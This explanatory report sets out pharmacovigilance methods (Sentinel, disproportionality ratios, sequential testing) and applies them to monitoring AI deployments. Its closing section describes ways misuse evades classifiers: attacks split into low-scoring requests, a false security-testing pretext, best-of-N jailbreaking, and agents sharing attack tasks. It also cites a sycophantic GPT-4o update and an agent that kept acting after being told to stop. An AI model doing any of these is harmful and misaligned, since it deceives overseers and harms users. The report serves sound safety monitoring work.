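Suppose one insurer reports 30 infections among 20,000 users and another reports 50 among 30,000. The FDA learns that 80 of 50,000 users (0.16%) had an infection, and no patient's record leaves either insurer. An AI provider could try collecting similar counts from customers that won't let it store their text.

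In April 2024 the system covered 128.7 million people whose insurers were still adding new data. It held 371 million patient identifiers in total, more than the population of the United States, presumably because people who change insurers can get a second identifier.

The FDA worked on 86 Sentinel studies between 2022 and 2024, which contributed to one product withdrawal and four changes to drug labels. In 17 studies, the FDA concluded that it didn't need to act. For example, it checked whether ustekinumab, a drug that suppresses the immune system, caused more serious infections in people with Crohn's disease than its label suggested, and decided that the existing warning was adequate. Voluntary reports can't give this kind of reassurance, because a lack of reports could mean either that no infections occurred or that doctors didn't report them.

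Sentinel often can't answer the FDA's question. Insurance claims record a patient's diagnoses but little clinical detail, and many harms never lead to a claim. According to FDA minutes of a meeting with drug companies, most of these failures result from the limits of claims data and gaps in the available methods.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, sponsored by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), checks its data more often. In *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events*, Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues describe how it began to monitor a new meningitis vaccine for adolescents. Eight health plans updated their files every week with new vaccinations and diagnoses. Analysts chose in advance which illnesses to watch, then compared the number of cases after vaccination with the number expected without the vaccine. Weekly checks will eventually turn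 up a high count by chance, so the team used a statistical test designed for repeated checks.

A device registry has to collect its own data because insurance bills often don't name the device model. Hospitals that take part in the American College of Cardiology's CathPCI Registry fill in a form for every procedure to open a blocked heart artery, even when it goes well. The form records the patient's condition, the devices used and any complications. This takes staff time, but it gives researchers both the failures and the total number of procedures, with far more detail than a bill contains.

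### A closure device that looked normal to each hospital

To reach a blocked heart artery, a doctor often threads a thin tube through an artery in the groin. The doctor then has to seal the hole, sometimes with a vascular closure device. One of these devices, Mynx, was already suspected of causing more complications than its competitors.

Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017), in *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, used the CathPCI Registry to compare patients who got a Mynx vascular-closure device with similar patients who got another closure device. The American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Looks at Safety of Vascular-Closure Device* (2017) gives the number of Mynx patients as 73,124, treated between January 2011 and September 2013. Bleeding or other injuries to the blood vessel occurred in 1.2% of the patients with a Mynx and 0.8% of those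 with another device, a relative risk of 1.59.

NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors, called the absolute differences small but significant. If the 0.4-percentage-point difference applied to everyone who got the device, about 290 more patients would have had complications. A hospital that used the device on 250 people a year would see three complications instead of two. No doctor there could have noticed the increase, so they would have had nothing unusual to report.

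Resnic and colleagues report that the first alerts came within 12 months of monitoring, and they confirmed the alerts in a later group of 48,992 patients. But the study wasn't randomised, so doctors may have chosen the Mynx for patients who differed in ways the registry didn't record, and matching can't correct for those differences. Doctors also couldn't read the results until January 2017, more than three years after the last of the 73,124 procedures.

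The same arithmetic applies to a model update that raises the share of harmful answers from 8 in 1,000 to 12 in 1,000. A physician who reads a few drafts a day wouldn't notice the increase, but someone comparing a month of scores from before the update with a month from after it might, if the classifier hadn't changed and its scores were correlated with the harm.

### How early rofecoxib's heart risk was visible

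More than 80 million people took rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004. It raised the risk of heart attacks. Voluntary reporting is badly suited to revealing such an increase, because older people with arthritis also have heart attacks without the drug. *The Tell-Tale Heart*, a study of hospital data on rofecoxib, notes that a doctor in those years would have been very unlikely to connect a heart attack with the drug, and therefore to report it.

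Researchers have since used old data from the period to estimate when active surveillance would have detected harm. In *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007), Brown and colleagues used claims from nine American health plans to test five combinations of a drug and a harm it was known to cause, and two combinations with no known link. They detected four of the five known harms, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and had no false alarms on the other two combinations. Rofecoxib, one of the drugs they studied, stayed on the market for 64 months, so even the slowest detection would have come about two years before its withdrawal if surveillance had started at launch.

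Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues compared the two methods directly in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (2018). Their active data came from seven health databases covering about 30 million people in four European countries. For passive data they used VigiBase, the World Health Organization's collection of voluntary reports from more than 100 countries.

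The health databases showed a strong signal in the third quarter of 2000. People taking rofecoxib had 4.5 times the rate of heart attacks of people not taking it (95% confidence interval 2.84 to 6.72). The first VigiBase report that named rofecoxib as the suspected cause of a heart attack arrived at the end of 2003. The reports didn't cross the threshold for a signal until the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug.

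VigiBase received 2,422 such reports. About 93% of them described heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but that people reported only after the risk became news. Doctors may have felt more confident about reporting, and some patients may have been considering a lawsuit. A chart of these reports would make the danger appear to rise steeply after people had stopped taking the drug.

The four-year gap probably overstates the advantage of active surveillance. The relative risk in the European databases later settled at around 2, so the early figure was much too high. Patadia and colleagues didn't adjust for other differences between people who took rofecoxib and those who didn't, and they estimate that real investigators would have waited another six months to a year for the data.

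The choice of method can also change how soon a risk is detected by a year or more. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) analysed British general practice records, counting strokes and heart failure as well as heart attacks. The risk showed up within two years of rofecoxib's launch when they compared the three months before each patient's event with earlier periods for the same patient, but it took three years when they compared these patients with other rofecoxib users of the same age and sex. A Danish study they cite detected the risk after 1.5 years with one method and 3.5 years with another.

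Mark McClellan, a former head of the FDA, hoped that a large enough database could have found the problem with rofecoxib (Vioxx) in "three or four months instead of five years" (CNNMoney, *The plan to prevent the next Vioxx*, 2007). Patadia and colleagues came closest. Patients in their databases began taking rofecoxib in the spring of 2000, so the signal appeared within about six months of use, not counting the delay in getting the data. The other studies suggest that a year and a half or more is realistic.

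All of these researchers knew the answer before they started. An analyst in 2000 would have been watching hundreds of drugs for many possible harms, and would have had to pick out this signal from false ones. The replays show that the evidence was in the records, but not that anyone would have acted on it.

There is good reason to doubt that anyone would have acted on a warning from health records. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of a large trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. At the time, people explained the difference by supposing that naproxen protected the heart. The label got a warning in April 2002, and Merck withdrew the drug only after another trial had compared it with a placebo. Health records might have helped to settle the argument in 2000, because Patadia and colleagues compared rofecoxib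 with no rofecoxib, and a protective effect of naproxen can't explain that result. But a regulator that had explained away a randomised trial could have done the same with health records.

### What voluntary reports do well

The best example of passive surveillance working is RotaShield, the first American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. It went on sale in 1998. Some infants who got it developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. By July 1999 the national system for voluntary vaccine reports had received reports of 15 cases. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies estimated the risk at roughly one additional case for every 10,000 vaccinated infants.

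This took less than a year from licensing, faster than most of the rofecoxib replays. Conditions were unusually good because intussusception is rare and dramatic, so doctors remember it, and most of the infants fell ill within about a week of a dose. The trials before licensing had also recorded five cases among about 10,000 vaccinated infants, too few to prove anything but enough to put the condition on the label and make doctors alert to it.

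The voluntary reports couldn't establish the risk by themselves. The CDC estimated that, with about 1.5 million doses given, 14 to 16 infants would have had intussusception within a week of a dose by coincidence. Slightly fewer cases than that were reported. The number was still alarming because voluntary systems receive reports of only a fraction of cases, but nobody could know what fraction. Investigators had to count cases among vaccinated and unvaccinated infants at health plans and hospitals.

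Drug regulators have relied on this kind of evidence for most decisions to withdraw a medicine because of adverse reactions. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for the best evidence available before each medicine was first withdrawn. For 330 of the 462 (71%, though the abstract gives 72%), the best evidence was case reports. The review's scale puts some small comparative studies in the same category, so a few of these decisions may have been based on more than case reports.

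Reliance on case reports has fallen. They were the main evidence for withdrawing 85% of the medicines in the review that were launched in the 1950s, 64% of those from the 1990s and 35% of those from 2000 to 2008, although the last group has only 26 medicines. The review covers only withdrawn medicines, so it can't include a drug that raises the risk of a common illness without anyone having reported it.

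The median time from the first published report of a reaction to the first withdrawal was 6 years, and for a quarter of the medicines it was 15 years or more. For medicines launched after 1960, the median was 3 years. Some of this delay is sensible, because a single report may be a coincidence and withdrawing a useful drug also harms patients. But a regulator that has one report and doesn't know how many people took the drug can do little except wait for more reports. Onakpoya and colleagues also found that withdrawal didn't follow any faster when the first report came sooner after launch.

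The two methods work best in sequence. FDA staff came across a doctor's published report of an infant who had developed dangerously low blood sugar while taking nadolol, a heart drug also given for a type of birthmark. Nobody had been searching the databases for this problem. A case report can't show how common a problem is, so the staff used insurers' records in Sentinel to find out how many children took nadolol and related drugs, what for, and how often their blood sugar fell too low. The FDA changed the labels to warn about the risk in children and in anyone else who can't describe the symptoms.

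### The FDA's systems in 2026

The FDA changed both its passive and its active surveillance systems in 2025 and 2026. On 11 March 2026 it launched the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), according to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*. FDA officials had been processing about six million reports a year in seven databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run. AEMS replaces those databases, including MAUDE, the device database that showed surgeons so few stapler failures.

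The agency now aims to publish reports in real time, whereas it updated some of its old databases quarterly. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's guide for manufacturers, device reports in AEMS go back to 1986, while MAUDE offered only the last decade. A surgeon searching for a faulty instrument should find more reports sooner. But AEMS is still passive, and faster publication won't get busy doctors to file reports.

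The FDA plans a more radical change to Sentinel. In the next version, Sentinel 3.0, it wants to put the data on one central platform instead of leaving it with the insurers, and have its own staff run the analyses. The agency described this plan to drug companies in November 2025, according to the minutes (FDA, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization*, 2025). The platform would include more laboratory results and doctors' notes, which could fix some of the gaps in claims data. But insurers would no longer be able to take part without handing over patients' records.

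Sentinel 3.0 was still a plan in 2026. The FDA was considering hiring a single contractor to buy and license the data, and storing it on a separate government-owned platform, according to a notice reproduced in HigherGov's *Sentinel 3.0 2026 Updated Market Research* (2026). To keep the existing system running, the FDA gave Harvard Pilgrim Health Care a contract worth up to $31.7 million, according to HigherGov's *Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* (2026). The contract ran from March to September 2026, with an option to continue until September 2027. In its talks with industry, the FDA asked for money to maintain Sentinel but not to expand it.

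The FDA is keeping the older design for vaccines and other biological products. In their separate network, called BEST, several partners hold the data. FedOps (2026), a contracting site, lists an April 2026 notice in which the agency said it intended to keep BEST running without interruption.

### Why classifiers need open reports beside them

Scoring all of a product's traffic resembles Sentinel in the ways that matter most for counting, but the scores don't record outcomes. An insurance claim for a heart attack shows that a patient was ill, while a deployer who sees a high self-harm score still doesn't know what the person did after closing the chat.

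Some deployers could find out how much harm the text did. An insurer can check whether claimants who received high-scoring letters appealed or complained more often than others. A crisis service that calls people back can record how they are, and a hospital can see which drafts its physicians rewrote. Without a link between scores and outcomes, scoring is active surveillance of harmful text, and the deployer has to guess at the harm.

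A classifier also scores only the categories it is given. None of the four main categories in Google's adjustable filters covers an invented legal deadline or a letter that omits the claimant's right to appeal, so a model could make either mistake thousands of times with every score close to zero.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later said that none of its checks before release had specifically measured flattery. Users noticed within days and posted examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update. A filter for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm would have given most of those conversations low scores because they contained nothing offensive.

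Investigators can try to search for harms without choosing one first. Since 2022, the FDA has routinely used Sentinel to scan for unexpected illnesses among people taking widely used new drugs. By the end of 2024, two of these scans had produced statistically significant alerts, and the FDA closed both after an initial review because neither justified further study. Most of the scans' results matched what the drugs' trials had already shown. A deployer's nearest equivalent is reading a random sample of conversations, but a problem that affects 1 in 5,000 conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 200.

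Users see every conversation, and the people who receive a company's letters see every letter. Few of them will report a problem, but one good report may be enough to start an investigation, as it was with nadolol. If a claimant complains that a letter left out the right to appeal, the insurer can check every letter it has saved for the same omission, then count the people affected and write to them. The complaint form needs a free-text box, because a menu of only the classifier's own categories would leave the claimant nowhere to describe the missing paragraph.

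## How signals are found in safety databases

The European Medicines Agency's database, EudraVigilance, received almost 1.8 million reports of suspected drug reactions in 2025, according to the agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Someone reading them one by one would have little chance of noticing that a particular drug had unusually many reports of liver failure. Agencies therefore use software to search for signals, which are patterns that suggest a product may cause a harm and warrant investigation. An AI provider with thousands of deployers has the same difficulty spotting patterns by reading individual reports.

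### Comparing shares of reports

Because voluntary reports lack a denominator, statisticians compare one drug's reports with those for other drugs, a method they call disproportionality analysis.

Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, and 1,000 of them are about one drug:

| | Mention liver failure | Don't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 | 99,000 |

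Liver failure appears in 3% of reports for the drug but only 0.2% of reports for other drugs. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains why this difference is suspicious. Most other drugs don't cause liver failure, so the 0.2% should reflect how often it happens to people taking any medicine. If this drug didn't cause it either, its percentage should be about the same.

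The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 14.9

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead, dividing the reports that mention liver failure by those that don't:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = 15.3

The results are close because liver failure is rare in both rows.

The information component (IC) compares the number of reports received with the number expected if the drug and the illness were unrelated. Liver failure appears in 230 of all 100,000 reports, so the drug's 1,000 reports should include 2.3. They include 30, about 13 times as many. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, so it rises by 1 each time the ratio doubles. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that produces an IC of 3.7 here.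 A common variant adds half a report to both the observed and the expected count, which lowers the IC to 3.4. The adjustment makes little difference with 30 reports, but it prevents a single report from producing a very high ratio. If an agency expected 0.01 reports and got one, the plain ratio would be 100 and the adjusted ratio about 3.

These are the usual rules for a signal, as Cutroneo and colleagues list them:

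| Measure | Value in the example | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 14.9 | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and at least three reports |
| ROR | 15.3 | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 1, with at least three reports |
| IC | 3.4 | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 |

Evans, Waller and Davis proposed the PRR rule in 2001, and Bate and colleagues introduced the IC in 1998 for the World Health Organization's database. Chi-square measures how far a table is from what chance would likely produce. It is about 326 here, and the example passes every rule easily.

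Agencies can also apply the confidence interval rule to the PRR, as EMA did when it tested its methods on EudraVigilance. The lower end of the interval, 10.2 in the example, falls further below the ratio when there are few reports, so the ratio must be higher to pass.

A PRR of 14.9 doesn't mean the drug makes liver failure 14.9 times as likely. The ratio could be high partly because the drug causes few other problems and so has few reports in total. Cutroneo and colleagues call the result a "signal of disproportionate reporting" to distinguish it from a risk, and they insist that someone with clinical training read the reports behind it. They also complain that many published papers skip this step.

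### When the ratio misleads

The same table can go wrong in several ways, even if the arithmetic is right:

| What changes | The drug's liver failure reports | All the drug's reports | Other drugs' liver failure reports | All other drugs' reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 1,000 | 200 | 99,000 | 14.9 |
| People report only 6% of everything | 1.8 | 60 | 12 | 5,940 | 14.9 |
| Another drug adds 2,000 liver failures in 10,000 reports | 30 | 1,000 | 2,200 | 109,000 | 1.5 |
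| A news story prompts 90 more reports | 120 | 1,090 | 200 | 99,000 | 54.5 |

Suppose the original table counted every case that occurred, but people reported only 6% of them, the median reporting rate in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*. The ratio stays the same because every cell shrinks by the same proportion, which is a major strength of the method. But the agency can now expect only 1.8 reports of liver failure with the drug, and it has about a 27% chance of reaching the usual minimum of three. If cases occur at a rate of 30 a year, the third report would take 20 months to arrive on average.

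Underreporting doesn't always shrink the cells of the table equally. A doctor who believes a drug is safe may well blame a patient's liver failure on drinking and not report it. If doctors reported 6% of the drug's liver failures but 12% of everything else, the PRR would fall by half, to about 7.5.

Masking occurs when one product supplies so many reports of an event that it raises the expected count for other products. In the example, the original drug's PRR falls to 1.5, below the required minimum of 2, although nothing about the drug has changed. The drug still passes the confidence interval rule, with a lower bound of 1.04, but it would fail that rule too with 28 reports instead of 30.

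Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, found masking among 20.7 million reports to the FDA. They were studying osteonecrosis, the death of bone from loss of blood supply. As a check, they looked at 34 drugs with no plausible way of causing it, such as antihistamines and statins. These drugs should have had RORs near 1, but all were below 1 and the median was 0.16. A few groups of drugs supplied so many osteonecrosis reports that the other drugs looked protective. When the team removed those groups and recalculated, the other estimates rose about 2.35-fold.

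One group of products can dominate a comparison. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* counted 4,159,820 reports for five COVID-19 vaccines in EudraVigilance and 114,025 for 47 comparators. An average across all these products would reflect almost only the COVID-19 vaccines. Still, serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mostly affects rarely reported events, according to *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*. Smaller databases are probably more prone to it.

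Publicity raises the count for one product, which is the opposite of masking. In New Zealand, patients taking the antidepressant venlafaxine had to switch to a different brand. According to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, the national monitoring centre had been getting 6 reports a month about the drug, but it averaged 79 a month during four months of television coverage. Some of these patients may have had nocebo symptoms, which people develop because they expect them, rather than symptoms caused by the new brand.

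If a news story raised all of a drug's reports in the same proportion, the PRR wouldn't change. It rises when the story names one illness and people report that illness. In the table, 90 extra reports nearly quadruple the ratio, even though no one else was harmed.

Lawsuits can distort the figures even more. Qi and colleagues found an ROR of 157.9 for osteonecrosis with tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug that was the subject of mass litigation in the US. Lawyers had supplied 84.5% of the cases. The ROR was 6.33 among reports from health professionals, 6.24 in Canada's database and 10.5 in Japan's. The drug may still have a real effect, but an analyst who saw only the first figure would have badly misjudged its size. Qi and colleagues could correct for the lawyers' reports because the database recorded who sent each one.

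### How often the methods are right

To test a method, researchers need pairs of drugs and harms for which they already know whether the drug causes the harm. The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) assembled one widely used set of 398 pairs. It covers 181 drugs and four harms (heart attack, kidney failure, liver injury and bleeding in the upper gut), according to *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events*. A European project, EU-ADR, made another set.

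In *Evaluating performance of electronic healthcare records and spontaneous reporting data*, Patadia and Schuemie (2014) tested signal detection for ten harms in the FDA's voluntary drug reports and EU-ADR's health records. The voluntary reports produced signals for 77% of the true reactions and no signal for 98% of the false ones. The health records produced signals for 45% to 73% of the true reactions and no signal for 82% to 96% of the false ones.

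The test favoured voluntary reports, which appeared to do better. Once a regulator warns about a reaction, doctors report it more, as they did with rofecoxib, which makes it easier to find in reports. They may also prescribe the drug more carefully, which would make the reaction harder to find in health records. When Patadia and Schuemie used only data from before the first regulatory action, they detected substantially more reactions in the health records.

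They also found that 97% of the signals from voluntary reports were correct. The share would be much lower in everyday screening, because a test set contains many true reactions, while most pairs of a drug and an illness are unrelated. If 100 of 10,000 pairs were true reactions, a method with the same accuracy would find 77 of them and raise 198 false alarms, so only 28% of its signals would be correct.

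Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014), in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, built a harder test from reactions that the FDA first added to drug labels in 2013. They took 62 of these and 75 false drug-reaction pairs, then tested how well the FDA's reports would have separated them in earlier years. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a method scores a true reaction higher than a false one, and ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect method. The AUC was 0.81 with all the data, 0.77 with data up to about a year before the label changes, and 0.70 with data up to about five years before. These figures may be too high, because the FDA bases some label changes partly on voluntary reports.

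Harpaz and colleagues used the FDA's main algorithm, which pulls ratios based on few reports towards 1. The median score for the true reactions was only 1.65, even with all the data. A common rule for this algorithm requires the lower end of the interval to be at least 2, so the rule would have missed more than half of the true reactions.

Results on well-known harms can also lead to bad advice about new ones. Earlier researchers who searched the medical literature recommended treating a drug and a harm as a signal once there were three articles about them. Harpaz and colleagues found that a threshold of one article worked much better on the new reactions. Many evaluations share this weakness, because 15 of the 25 reviewed in *Methods for drug safety signal detection* used data sets from the same three projects.

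According to EMA, the choice of threshold matters more than whether the PRR, ROR or IC is used. A low threshold produces more signals than anyone can investigate, while a high one delays or misses true signals. To reduce false alarms, EMA recommends raising the minimum number of reports before raising the required ratio, because a real reaction may increase the risk only slightly. It also advises each organisation to test its method on its own database, since performance varies between databases and changes over time.

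Most signals from software and other screening are not confirmed on review. In 2025, EMA staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail. The EU's drug safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year. Of these, 33 came from EMA, roughly 3% of the potential signals it had examined, and 27 came from national agencies. The committee recommended new product information for 26 of the 60 and had not finished assessing another 21.

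Signals that academics publish often get no such review. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* searched for later research on 56 suspected reactions and found no study confirming any of them. In most cases nobody seems to have checked, so the signals weren't necessarily false.

### Testing the same data every month

In active surveillance, analysts can compare the number of harms with the number they would expect, but each weekly or monthly check is another chance for a false alarm.

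Suppose a clinic tests each month's new data separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. Over a year, the risk of at least one false alarm is 46%. If the clinic instead tests all the data collected so far, the risk rises more slowly because each test reuses the earlier months, but ten tests still raise it from 5% to about 19%.

The usual solution is a higher threshold that keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5% over all the planned checks. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that an early method, Wald's sequential test, requires the analyst to decide in advance how large an increase to look for, such as a doubling. The Vaccine Safety Datalink developed a version called MaxSPRT that doesn't need this guess.

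Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, describe how MaxSPRT works. At each check, the analyst compares the observed count so far (O) with the expected count (E). If O is higher, the score is:

LLR = O × ln(O / E) − (O − E)

Otherwise the score is zero. Before monitoring starts, the analyst fixes the threshold by using a computer to simulate many histories, for example a million, in which the product causes no harm. The threshold is the value that the highest score exceeds in only 5% of these histories. The analyst declares a signal the first time the real score passes it.

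Suppose the clinic upgrades its model and plans 12 monthly checks for dangerous answers. After six months it would expect 20 at the old rate, but its reviewers have confirmed 29, which gives a score of 1.8. The threshold for a single test is about 1.35, so a clinic that ignored its earlier checks would raise the alarm. The threshold for 12 checks is roughly 2.7, so the clinic should keep watching. If reviewers had confirmed 32 dangerous answers, the score would be 3.0, which is a signal.

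A higher threshold also makes the clinic slower to detect a real problem. A crisis service might reasonably accept more false alarms to get warnings sooner, since a missed fault could lead to a death, while an unnecessary review takes a few hours.

This kind of monitoring is routine for vaccines. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviewed 18 such studies and found that 56% tested their data weekly and 61% used some form of the probability ratio test. Two-thirds aimed only to detect signals and reported no thorough follow-up.

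Correcting for repeated checks doesn't help if the expected count is wrong. Schuemie and colleagues showed this with records from the 2009–2010 swine flu vaccination campaign. They chose 93 conditions that the vaccine doesn't cause, such as a bruised toe, so every signal would be a false alarm. They compared vaccinated people with people who had visited a doctor the year before, adjusting for age and sex, and tested the data monthly for nine months.

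| Correction | False alarm rate (target 5%) |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| Repeated checks only | 18.3% |
| Bias only | 10.8% |
| Both | 5.4% |

To correct for bias, the team measured how far the results for the harmless conditions differed from zero effect, and required a new result to stand out from that spread. Bias was the larger problem here, and more data would not have removed it, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. A different design, which compared each vaccinated person with the same person at other times, largely avoided the bias and had a false alarm rate of 4.3% without any correction.

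Changes in record-keeping can cause this kind of bias. While developing its methods, the Vaccine Safety Datalink team tried them on two types of whooping cough vaccine. The older type seemed to cause fewer seizures, the opposite of what earlier trials had suggested. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* explains that recorded seizures had been rising over time, most likely because the health plans had become better at collecting data. An improved classifier could mislead a deployer in the same way.

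*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that the threshold also depends on earlier data staying the same. If the clinic's reviewers change their minds about ten answers from March, the April test is no longer the one the clinic planned. The clinic should wait until reviewers have finished reviewing a month's answers before counting them.

### Deployments as products

A provider could build the same two-by-two table for AI, with deployments in place of drugs and harm categories in place of illnesses. What it can calculate depends on which records exist.

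An AI provider that has only complaints must, like a drug agency, compare shares of reports. Public incident databases would be a poor source for this comparison because they depend on news coverage and many of their cases come from the best-known companies. Publicity and masking would distort the ratios.

If a provider saves only high scores and doesn't count the requests it scored, it must also compare each category's share of the high scores. This can mislead it when a deployer reduces false alarms. Suppose a hospital's tool has 1,000 high scores in a month, 30 for self-harm and the rest mostly false alarms for violence. With the same background as in the liver failure example, its PRR for self-harm is 14.9. The hospital then rewords an instruction, which removes 700 false alarms. Self-harm now makes up 30 of its 300 high scores, and the PRR rises to 49.5 although the tool's handling of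 self-harm hasn't changed.

Counting all scored responses solves this. If the filter scored 500,000 responses in each month and gave 30 of them high self-harm scores, the rate was 6 per 100,000 both before and after the fix. The provider needs to store only these two totals, not any text. It should divide by scored responses, not all responses. If the filter failed on 100,000 of the 500,000 responses, the 30 high scores came from the other 400,000, and the rate was 7.5 per 100,000.

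When a deployer turns detection off, its row disappears from the table. The provider may know from its bills how many requests the deployer made, but none of them were scored, so it can't count the high scores or calculate their rate. The missing data also affects everyone else's ratios. In the masking example, a product with 2,000 events lowered another product's PRR from 14.9 to 1.5. If the larger product were a deployment with scoring off, the smaller one's PRR would return to 14.9, and it would appear to be the worst on the platform.

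Even with complete data, a moderation firm would always produce a signal for hate speech. The EMA advises analysing subgroups, such as patients of similar age or from the same region. In large databases, subgroup analysis found more true reactions with fewer false alarms. A provider could similarly compare moderation firms with each other if it had enough of them.

The provider would also have to limit the number of comparisons. With 10,000 deployments and four categories, there are 40,000 pairs to check. If no deployment had a problem, about 2.5% of the pairs could still pass the confidence interval rule by chance, causing 1,000 false alarms each time the check is run. The provider could require more high scores before raising an alarm, or begin with the deployments where a failure would do the most damage.

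### Filtered and unfiltered deployments

A provider can't tell whether turning off blocking leads to more harm just by comparing customers who turned it off with those who left it on. The two groups differ in other ways, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Suppose blocking halves the share of harmful responses that reach users, on fiction sites and in office tools alike. Fiction sites have far more harmful responses to begin with, and most of them turn the filter off:

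| | Harmful responses with blocking off | Harmful responses with blocking on |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction sites | 900 of 90,000 (1%) | 50 of 10,000 (0.5%) |
| Office tools | 2 of 10,000 (0.02%) | 9 of 90,000 (0.01%) |
| Total | 902 of 100,000 (0.9%) | 59 of 100,000 (0.06%) |

Turning off blocking doubles the rate of harm in each kind of product, but anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that it makes harm 15 times as common.

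The comparison can also be biased against blocking. On Azure, customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the main filters, and those that get it may be large companies with lawyers and safety staff. If they have fewer harmful responses than the small companies that must keep the filters on, blocking will look useless or even dangerous. On Google Cloud, the filters are off by default, and the customers who turned blocking on may be the ones who already had a problem, which would also make blocking look worse than it is.

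Comparing similar products helps, but a provider won't know every difference that matters. It can check for hidden differences by comparing the first prompt of each conversation in the filtered and unfiltered groups. The filter hasn't blocked anything yet, so if first prompts score high more often in the unfiltered group, the users or their tasks probably differed from the start. This works only if detection is on in both groups.

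A deployer can instead compare its own product before and after it changes the setting, much as the vaccine researchers compared people with themselves. This controls for lasting differences between companies, but not for other changes that happen at the same time. For example, a fiction site may turn off blocking on the same day it opens a section for adults.

Random assignment gives the most reliable comparison. For each claim, an insurer on Azure could have its software choose at random between a guardrail that blocks and one that only annotates. A reviewer who doesn't know which guardrail was used could then read a sample of the resulting letters. This wouldn't expose claimants to harm, because an employee approves the letters before they go out. A crisis service has no such safeguard, so it shouldn't run the experiment.

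Often a deployer just wants to know how much harm its filter would have stopped. In observe-only mode, it can count the responses that scored above the old threshold and have someone read them, without needing a comparison group.

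## Monitoring customers who do not allow data retention

A provider can count high scores without keeping anyone's text, but some misuse never produces a high score because each request looks harmless. Its purpose becomes clear only when someone reads many requests together, and under a zero data retention agreement the provider has no stored text to read. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on how to handle this. Both then built systems that store customers' text where the provider's own staff can't read it.

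### Misuse spread over many requests

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against companies and government agencies. The hackers gave the model small tasks one at a time and claimed to be testing a client's defences. Many of those tasks could have come from an honest security tester.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave a simpler example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

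Suppose a filter blocks requests that score above 0.9, and an attacker divides a break-in into 40 requests that score about 0.2 each. If the provider deletes every request, it cannot compare the fortieth with the earlier ones. If it keeps only the scores, it has 40 low scores, which a morning of ordinary IT work would also produce. If it keeps the text, its software can process the requests in order and detect that they progress from listing one company's servers to copying its customer records.

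Scores are probably enough to catch cruder attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works. If each variation has a 1% chance, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But the failed attempts would usually leave a long run of high scores on one account, which a provider could notice without keeping any text.

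Stolen passwords are harder to detect. Each of a thief's requests can look ordinary on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A sudden burst of traffic at three in the morning might reveal the theft, but a patient thief could avoid notice by spreading requests over normal working hours.

Agents add to the problem because they can divide the work among themselves. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that Anthropic reported in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. One agent handed attack tasks to others and kept stolen passwords between sessions. An agent can also do damage that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after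 its user has told it to stop. Software has to compare the user's instruction with what the agent did afterwards to detect this.

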